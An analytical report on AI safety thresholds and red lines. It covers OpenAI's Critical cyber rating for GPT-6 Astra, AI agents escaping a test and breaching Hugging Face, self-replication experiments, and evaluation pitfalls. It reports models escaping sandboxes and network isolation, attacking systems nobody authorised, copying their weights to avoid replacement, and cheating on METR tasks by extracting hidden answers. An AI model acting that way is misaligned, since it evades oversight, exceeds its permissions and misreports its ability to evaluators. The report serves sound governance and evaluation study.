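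This explanation fits the dropped pause better than the repeated changes to the definition. A law that bound every developer would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of declaring that the threshold had been crossed. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether to measure the code that AI writes, the research it leads or the pace of progress, and in the summer of 2026 those measures produced very different results.

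## OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical, the top level for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has apparently never declared that a model crossed its automated-research threshold, but OpenAI declared this crossing and changed its security and release plans in response. Yet in July, AI agents running on other OpenAI models, none of them rated Critical, had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

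### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI designed the framework to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, while a Critical capability creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. The cyber definitions refer to "zero-day" exploits, working attacks on flaws the software's makers don't yet know about.

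| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Strong security for the model, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misaligned (unintended) behaviour before large-scale internal use |
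| Critical | Build working zero-day exploits of every severity, with no human help, for many well-protected critical systems in real use, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified Critical standards for safeguards and security, then safeguards during development as well as before release |

The boundary between High and Critical is hard to locate. In December 2025, OpenAI explained High as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model that can do this is already close to meeting the Critical definition. The two levels differ mostly in how many systems the model can attack, how severe the flaws are and whether a person has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 critique,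 had singled out the cyber thresholds as a worry, partly because cyber was the only category in which crossing a threshold triggered safeguards against misalignment.

To judge whether a model has reached the Critical level, OpenAI runs automated tests with thresholds set in advance, then may add "deep dives" such as expert attacks or outside evaluations. No test score is decisive on its own, because a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

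### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the model's system card, this was a precaution. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, also received a High rating.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests. This was another case of precautionary activation, because OpenAI tightened its controls before deciding whether Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

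OpenAI made a firmer judgement 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen these flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra again did much better than Sol. In expert-led assessments, it found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and built working attacks on both.

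This is strong evidence about one browser and one operating system. The definition requires success against "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to extrapolate. It was probably right to, since waiting for proof across dozens of systems would have meant running a possibly Critical model under weaker controls. By then, OpenAI could also declare a crossing without holding back the model, because it announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

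That release began in stages on 3 September. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned wider access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Separate classifiers and closer monitoring of high-risk accounts were meant to catch what the model missed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

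### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI interrupted a good deal of work between July and October, but the threshold accounts for only part of it.

| What stopped | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Research uses of frontier models that could run code or use tools with internet access | The July breach | A limited, secure way to run code returned fairly quickly, and other work resumed case by case |
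| Some reinforcement learning on the latest models, including Astra | Mainly the July breach | Two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Astra's possible Critical rating | From 7 August, with much of it still on hold on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The breach and the possible rating | Until 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A new incident on 20 September | 11 days |

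OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet the new requirements, and this is the only pause that clearly resulted from the threshold alone. The largest training run restarted three weeks after the threshold was triggered, but OpenAI had given both the breach and the evidence about Astra as its reasons for slowing down. Its explanation of the two-week pause also changed slightly, from citing both developments in August to tying the pause to the breach in September.

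The framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified Critical standards. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. The requirement to halt never clearly applied, because in August OpenAI could still describe the Critical rating as unconfirmed, and when it confirmed the rating it also judged the safeguards sufficient.

In one respect, an early trigger should work this way, since a developer that prepares in time does not need to stop. But OpenAI was writing the standards in the same weeks that Astra had to meet them. In 2025, the company expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. It had not done so by the day of the designation, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version.

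The controls also came late, given that the Critical level is supposed to protect development. OpenAI could test Astra only once the model existed, and was already using it internally when the results came in. It began the release 27 days later. Most of Astra's development had therefore probably taken place before the stricter controls existed.

### The models behind the breach

Astra was not involved in the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) identified the models responsible as GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the prototype drove most of the activity. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rating for the prototype, but cannot have designated it Critical, because Astra was the first model to receive that designation.

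So models that OpenAI had not rated Critical caused serious harm from inside the company, before any release of the prototype and without a malicious customer. The monitoring that might have caught it was not running on the prototype. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

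His explanation leaves unclear whether the prototype had reached Critical. If it had not, then a model can do serious harm below the top threshold, and the framework had a gap. If it had, the threshold may have been in the right place, but nobody had measured the model properly. The breach gives some support to the second possibility. The agents planned and carried out an attack on a real company that nobody had told them to attack, which resembles the second part of the Critical definition. But it is debatable whether Hugging Face was a "hardened target", and OpenAI still described Sol as High in August.

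OpenAI built the framework to prevent catastrophes, and a threshold for catastrophic capability can be sound even if lesser harm occurs below it. The breach fell far short of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This defense is less convincing for the High level. In its 2025 description of High cyber risk, OpenAI warned that a model able to get past sandboxing (the isolation of a test system) or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. It had foreseen this type of failure at the level Sol had reached, but had not applied enough protection where the models were running.

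### Whether the threshold worked

The best evidence that the threshold worked is the set of measures OpenAI applied specifically to Astra. After 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, but required it for other models at least as capable as Sol only during reinforcement learning and evaluations. OpenAI also placed Astra, along with other cyber work, under its strictest security rules. The monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the models it covered, which a company would be reluctant to accept without a reason. OpenAI also restricted Astra's release because of the designation.

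It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without the Critical level. The breach came first, and a company that had just lost control of its agents would have tightened its security anyway. The threshold probably helped by giving staff an agreed reason to treat Astra more strictly than Sol, even though Astra had not caused the breach. Without it, OpenAI might have concentrated on fixing the weaknesses that the July agents had exploited.

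The case against the threshold is that it measured only what a model could do, while the breach also depended on what the models were inclined to do. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the company itself concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

OpenAI later tested this inclination directly. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the breach, and set traps to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests. Astra, the more capable model, never tried. Ranking the two models by cyber capability would therefore have reversed their order on this behaviour.

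Suppose, for illustration, that one model attempts a break-out in 56 per cent of its runs and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts, while another attempts it in 1 per cent of its runs and succeeds in half of those attempts.

| Model | Attempts | Success when it tries | Break-outs per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable, badly behaved | 56% | 10% | 56 |
| More capable, well behaved | 1% | 50% | 5 |
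| More capable, after its training fails | 56% | 50% | 280 |

While it behaves well, the more capable model causes less than a tenth as many break-outs as the less capable one. If its training goes wrong and it behaves as badly as the less capable model, it causes five times as many. Capability is therefore a poor guide to whether harm is likely soon, but it is still worth measuring, because it shows how much depends on the model's good behaviour and because a malicious user could direct the same ability at a target of their choice.

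A good result on a behaviour test is also limited evidence. If a model makes no attempts in 100 independent tests, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a company that ran 1,000 similar tasks might see about 30 attempts. A simulated trap may also fail to reproduce the conditions that lead a model to misbehave in real work.

The other main criticism is that the framework applied at the wrong stage. OpenAI tied most of its tests to planned deployments, although it could choose to apply the framework to a model during development if it forecast a severe risk. At the High level, OpenAI had to guard against misuse before external release. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. It had deliberately switched them off because evaluators must remove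 such restrictions to measure the most a model can do.

This makes a cyber threshold unusually hard to use. Unlike a written biology exam, which cannot release a pathogen, a realistic hacking test can itself cause harm because it gives a capable model the tools and encouragement to attack. Better elicitation makes the test more dangerous. Evaluators also need strong containment before they know how strong it has to be, because their best estimate of the model's ability comes from the test itself.

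Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. CyberScoop reports that this behaviour began in May, more than two months before the breach. A rule based on such incidents could have been triggered when the Critical level was not, provided that someone was watching for them.

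The threshold was a reasonable basis for deciding who should get Astra's strongest cyber functions, where malicious users were the main concern. It was much less useful for controlling OpenAI's own experiments, because the danger there depended on the models' behaviour and on containment, and because the company had misjudged the capability of the model that mattered most.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the incident of September

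OpenAI's next major decision to hold back a model depended on the model's behaviour in tests, not on a capability level. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, gave the model as an example of one the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

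The Critical level could hardly have led to this decision, because GPT-6 Astra had already reached that level and gone on sale, and the framework has no higher one. Once a developer has shown that it can release a Critical model safely, the rating alone gives it no reason to treat the next Critical model differently. But the evidence about alignment had changed, and the case for releasing the first Astra had partly rested on that evidence.

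OpenAI had stopped training again a few days before the report. On 20 September, a research model in training got past its network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. The company then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. As in July, the company stopped because of something a model had done, and no model had crossed a new capability threshold.

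Such incidents may have been fairly common. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The 80 incidents are alleged, and the count gives little indication of their severity. But if it is even roughly right, a rule that stopped all training after every incident would be unworkable, and OpenAI would need a threshold for incidents too.

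### The promised new framework

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment and to reflect more capable models and the settings in which they work, writing that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing document. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disputes this and says the team remains.

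OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for the safety evidence that staff should produce before a major training run continues, and said a framework to codify them was still being prepared. The company's list of safety publications, *Safety*, shows no revised version between 7 October and 9 November. By then OpenAI had changed much of its practice, adding safety reviews at each stage and wider monitoring, but the published definitions of High and Critical were still those of April 2025.

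OpenAI still supports thresholds. Around the start of December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability, according to the Greek trade publication InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

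OpenAI would base the levels largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. For the first level, OpenAI would mainly have to show that its safeguards still let people monitor the model, which it says becomes harder as capability grows. This requirement addresses what went wrong in July more directly than a test of hacking skill would.

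Perplexity, the measure that would trigger the requirement, does not show whether a model can attack a hardened system or whether it will stay within its instructions. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but outsiders cannot verify them because the company calculated them with internal code.

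## International red lines and the example of self-replication

OpenAI's proposed limits on superhuman AI would let a developer continue once it had shown its safeguards were adequate, whereas a red line forbids something outright.

People often confuse thresholds with red lines. The thresholds that companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit allowed for safeguards, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* used the stronger term. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in 2025, cites OpenAI's Critical level as a red line already in operation because it calls for a halt to development. But that halt is only temporary, and OpenAI has since released a Critical model.

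### Capability, behaviour and use

| What the red line forbids | Example | Evidence of a violation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability | An AI system that can copy itself across the internet unaided | Tests that draw out the most the system can do | Ordinary, useful skills may add up to the forbidden ability |
| A behaviour | An AI system copying itself without permission | Records of what systems do, and tests of what they try when they have the chance | The first clear evidence may be the harm itself |
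| A use | A government letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons | Inspection of the institution that uses the system | The institution may keep its arrangements secret |

If a model can copy itself but never does, it violates a red line on the capability but not one on the behaviour. For a red line on use, the model's ability hardly matters. Giving even a weak model control of nuclear missiles would violate the one in the table, while using a far stronger model to write software would not.

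Governments have made the most progress on red lines for how AI is used. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes. They did not need to work out how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous. But neither country can easily check whether the other is complying.

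### The Beijing statement

Scientists had proposed broader red lines that March in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that 24 experts signed it, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. The first of its five red lines is that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and assist. This red line covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

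The words "be able to" make this a red line on capability, while the next one on the list, against power seeking, concerns what systems do. The condition about approval fits a capability poorly, because a system that can copy itself on command can usually do so without a command, unless something prevents it. The condition about assistance matters much more, because almost any computer program can copy itself if people prepare everything for it. The signatories did not specify how much preparation counts as assistance.

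They wanted developers to bear the burden of proof and show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross a red line. They also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, and to have tests ready before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing a red line. Their prohibitions therefore depend on lower thresholds that give warning before a red line is reached.

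### The claim from Fudan University

Nine months later, four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that existing systems had crossed the red line on replication (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, two models that anyone could download and which ranked well below the best commercial ones. They connected each model to an agent program that let it plan, run commands on a computer and read the results. Then they told the system to replicate itself "as a running instance on the local device" and did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end.

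Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five. With so few trials, Llama's true success rate could be from about 19 to 81 per cent. Neither model refused. Some runs took more than 30 steps, and the systems found their own ways around obstacles such as missing software. In one failed trial, the system identified a possible conflict between programs and shut down the server running its own model, which ended the attempt.

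The researchers had supplied most of what a copy needed. The model's weights were on the computer, in a folder that also held scripts for starting the model and the agent program. The computer had eight high-end chips, enough to run two full systems at once. The model had to work out what the files did and start a second system without disturbing the first, but it did not have to steal weights, pay for or break into another computer, or avoid detection. In earlier experiments a system had copied itself to another machine over a local network, but the researchers had provided both machines. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that in other researchers' scenarios a system must first earn money and obtain chips, and they leave such tests to future work.

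They also report that a system could use replication to survive a shutdown. In that experiment, a person had added code that detected the shutdown signal and instructed the system to copy itself before it shut down. This shows what a malicious user could arrange, but it is not evidence that the model wanted to survive.

Pan and colleagues defend their design by saying that they followed OpenAI's and Google's methods, except that their agent program planned further ahead and reasoned in more detailed steps. Both companies had reported that their own models could not self-replicate. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), adds that earlier evaluations had tested only separate subtasks. These are fair criticisms of the companies' tests. If weaker models could complete the whole task with a slightly better agent program,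 the companies may have underestimated their own models.

### Results from the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a benchmark called RepliBench that includes the parts of the problem the Fudan researchers left out. It covers obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy of the model on it and keeping that copy running. Some tasks require a model to pass the identity checks that financial services require, or to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

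AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models had passed 60 per cent by summer 2025. AISI still judged that models were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", because the tasks were simplified and a real system would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy of themselves on a machine and maintain access to it.

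Success on separate tasks can make a system look more capable than it is. A system with a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent stages will complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. But improvements that might look modest on each test can raise the overall rate quickly. At 90 per cent per stage, the system would complete all four 66 per cent of the time, five times as often.

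AISI's judgement applies to models from 2025, and it warned that it might be underestimating what they could do. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that newer models can break into deliberately vulnerable machines on a test network and set up working AI systems there, which go on to do the same.

### Whether anyone has crossed the line

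Whether AI systems have crossed the Beijing red line depends mainly on what counts as assistance. If people may supply the weights, scripts and hardware, systems had crossed it by late 2024, as Pan and colleagues claim. If a system must obtain its own computing power and stay running on the open internet, AISI's results indicate that models had probably not crossed it by summer 2025. The experiments of 2026 make a crossing more plausible, but their targets were too weak to establish one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a definition between these two, requiring the copy to run on "other machines or clusters" without human supervision. Pan and colleagues' main trials would not meet it, because each took place on a single device.

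If the red line is about behaviour, those trials did not violate it, because the researchers had told the systems to replicate. There is some evidence of models trying to copy themselves without being told to. Air and colleagues cite one experiment in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced, and another in which more than half of the models tested attempted replication under operational pressure. Yet Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports AISI's view that there was "not yet evidence" of spontaneous attempts. Both can be true if "spontaneous" excludes situations that researchers designed to give a model a reason to replicate.

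The stricter reading of assistance is closer to the loss of control that the Beijing signatories feared. Copying files and starting a server are routine jobs for an AI system that helps programmers, so a ban on the ability shown at Fudan would cover many useful products. Pan and colleagues warn that removing the relevant material from training data would damage models' coding ability. They suggest training models to refuse to replicate, which would control behaviour and leave most of the ability in place.

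Self-replication is unusual among AI risks because, at least in theory, it has a real tipping point. Suppose that each copy tries to take over n computers before someone shuts it down, and that each attempt succeeds with probability p. On average, each copy then produces R new ones:

R = n × p

If R is below one, the copies die out, and if it is above one, they multiply until they run out of suitable computers. If one attempt in three succeeds and each copy tries two computers, R is 0.67, and 100 copies dwindle to about two after ten rounds. If each copy tries four computers, R is 1.33, and 100 copies become nearly 1,800 after ten rounds.

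There is a sharp line, but testing the model alone cannot locate it, because the same model could fall on either side depending on how many computers are poorly protected and how quickly defenders respond. A new flaw in widely used software could push a model over the line, and better security could move it back below.

### What governments did with the Global Call

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a think tank, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The signatories urge governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" international red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement.

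The organisers offered examples of red lines without endorsing a particular list. These included bans on unauthorised self-replication, AI control of nuclear launches and AI-driven mass surveillance. They left the definitions to scientists and diplomats, which probably made it easier to gather signatures but postponed the hardest disagreements. Their suggested timetable was also more modest than the demand, since the treaty would still have been unwritten at the deadline even if every step had succeeded. States would endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and help to define verifiable ones at a UN meeting in July. By the end of the year, a UN resolution or a joint ministerial statement would open the way to treaty negotiations.

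As of early December 2026, governments do not appear to have agreed on any new red line in response. The organisers had held six workshops and involved diplomats from more than 20 countries, and report that the same six areas of concern came up each time. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July but scheduled the second for May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. In September, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked the leading AI countries to agree on common guardrails. Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reports that President Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" that same week.

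Two declarations followed in November. On the 9th, President Macron of France gathered governments and companies for the Paris Call, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The signatories promised independent evaluations, a public collection of non-sensitive results and better warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to create ways to interrupt their models. None of the reported commitments prohibits a capability or a use, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French government's communiqué. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* named six countries that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according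 to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* stressed that this was an appeal, not an agreement, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. It also reported that negotiators had extended their talks on autonomous weapons until 2028. Diplomats have been discussing that possible red line since 2014.

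Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation helped negotiate an earlier UN agreement on digital technology. In an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, she attributes the slow progress partly to some developing countries' suspicion that talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology. She now sees more agreement on the need to manage risk. Testing and reporting may also be easier to agree on than prohibition because governments can start without first deciding where the danger lies.

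### The argument for retroactive commitments

Some AI safety advocates think developers have already passed the lines that should have stopped them. They propose "retroactive" if-then commitments, which involve imagining what conditions a careful person in 2020 would have accepted as reasons to halt AI development, checking whether today's systems meet those conditions, and then acting as if the industry had promised to halt if they were met.

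Advocates of a pause argue that in 2020, a model that deceived its developers or pretended to share their aims would have seemed a good reason to stop. Models have since done such things, at least in tests, and development has continued. If people are less alarmed now, advocates say, they may have grown used to the behaviour rather than learned that it is safe. Advocates want companies to pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They think a pause should begin when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if it has not clearly met each condition.

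The history of replication thresholds gives this argument some support. In 2024, Anthropic stopped treating early signs of replication as grounds for ASL-3 safeguards. As Air and colleagues recount, Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases. Over the same period, models became much better at AISI's replication tasks.

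The usual reply is that the early lines were badly drawn and that nobody came to harm when models passed them. Anthropic made its 2024 change because it had come to think the threshold was too low. An article in Transformer that broadly favoured if-then commitments argued that it was too early to put specific ones into law because too little was known about which capabilities to look for. Other early alarms have also looked premature. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* cites predictions that synthetic content alone would destroy democratic institutions. The two models in the Fudan experiment had been public for months when the researchers announced their result, and a year later AISI still saw only limited evidence of self-replication outside controlled environments.

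This reply works well against the Fudan version of the red line, which covered an ordinary skill. It is weaker as a general defence, because a good early trigger should fire before anyone comes to harm. Suppose someone thinks a line is equally likely to be well or badly placed, and that passing a well-placed line has a one in five chance of causing visible harm within two years. After two harmless years, they should still think there is a 44 per cent chance that the line is well placed.

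The retroactive argument has its own hindsight problem, because its advocates know what models went on to do when they imagine the promises of 2020 and can easily choose conditions that models have met. A pause that lasts until researchers agree could also last indefinitely. Companies' actual promises are a fairer test, and they usually required safeguards rather than a general halt. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because of the risk of biological weapons, so honouring its original replication threshold might have changed little from then on. A narrower rule could require any developer that drops a threshold to explain publicly, before its next release, why the danger that justified the threshold no longer applies.

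## One model, several measured capabilities

Pan and colleagues reported self-replication in fairly weak models after giving them an agent program that planned further ahead than the ones OpenAI and Google had used. Most capability scores depend on similar choices, such as which tools the model can use, how much of its earlier work it can see, how long it may run and how evaluators count doubtful successes. Changing these conditions can put the same model on the other side of a threshold.

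### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal, and the score compares their efficiency with that of people. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On the same day ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

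The main difference was the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect in July. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

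The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses "compaction", which condenses a long history instead of cutting off its beginning.

The two headline scores also came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
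|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's scores with the two harnesses differed by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Under a rule with an 80 per cent threshold, Astra would have stayed below the threshold at every effort level with the Standard harness and crossed it at every level with the other. Many news reports missed this distinction and compared Astra's 99.9 per cent, from the other harness, with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard one. The technology site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same mistake.

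The Standard harness lets ARC Prize compare models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Tests for a safety threshold need to include those features. OpenAI's products already retained reasoning and used compaction, so testing for dangerous capabilities with the Standard harness would have measured a weaker system than the one customers had.

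OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate, because a low score on a well-known benchmark is bad publicity. A developer has much less reason to look for settings that raise its model's score on a test of biological or cyber danger. The effect may also be smaller on other tests, since these games depend heavily on remembering earlier moves.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time. The horizon does not show how long a model can work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

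METR times specialists on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the model six times on each task. It then fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is roughly:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon, the value of t at which p is one half, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

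In June 2026, METR (2026) obtained three very different values of h for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On another, it put exploits into its interim submissions to uncover information about the hidden tests.

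| How METR counts cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol might have solved some of these tasks honestly |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No data remain for several of the most informative long tasks |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Sol gets credit for work it did not do |

A model's measured horizon depends on how evaluators count cheating. In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It cheats on four, solves three of the others and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent and its horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is above 20 hours. If evaluators discard the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 50 per cent and the horizon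 is exactly 20 hours.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that the lowest estimate put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest gave it a time horizon of nearly seven working weeks. If horizons double every four months, the difference amounts to about a year and a half of progress.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That inference was reasonable, but a trend is poor evidence that a particular model is not exceptional.

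Evaluators should probably count cheating differently for different thresholds. Stealing an answer does not show that a model can do research, so METR's usual method suits a research threshold. For a cyber threshold, though, finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is itself the relevant skill. About two weeks after METR published these results, agents running partly on Sol broke into Hugging Face.

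### How often a model must succeed

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model would therefore be well above a one-hour threshold at 50 per cent reliability but well below it at 80 per cent. Fitting the formula to these two values gives a b of about 0.58, which means that success declines slowly as tasks get longer.

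The level of reliability that matters depends on whether a user can recognise a failure and try again. An attacker finds out quickly whether an exploit works. If each attempt independently had a 50 per cent chance of working, five attempts would give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success.

METR's data suggest that repeated attempts help less than this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it has an even chance of solving a mixed task on each attempt, making five attempts instead of one raises the share of tasks solved from 50 to about 66 per cent.

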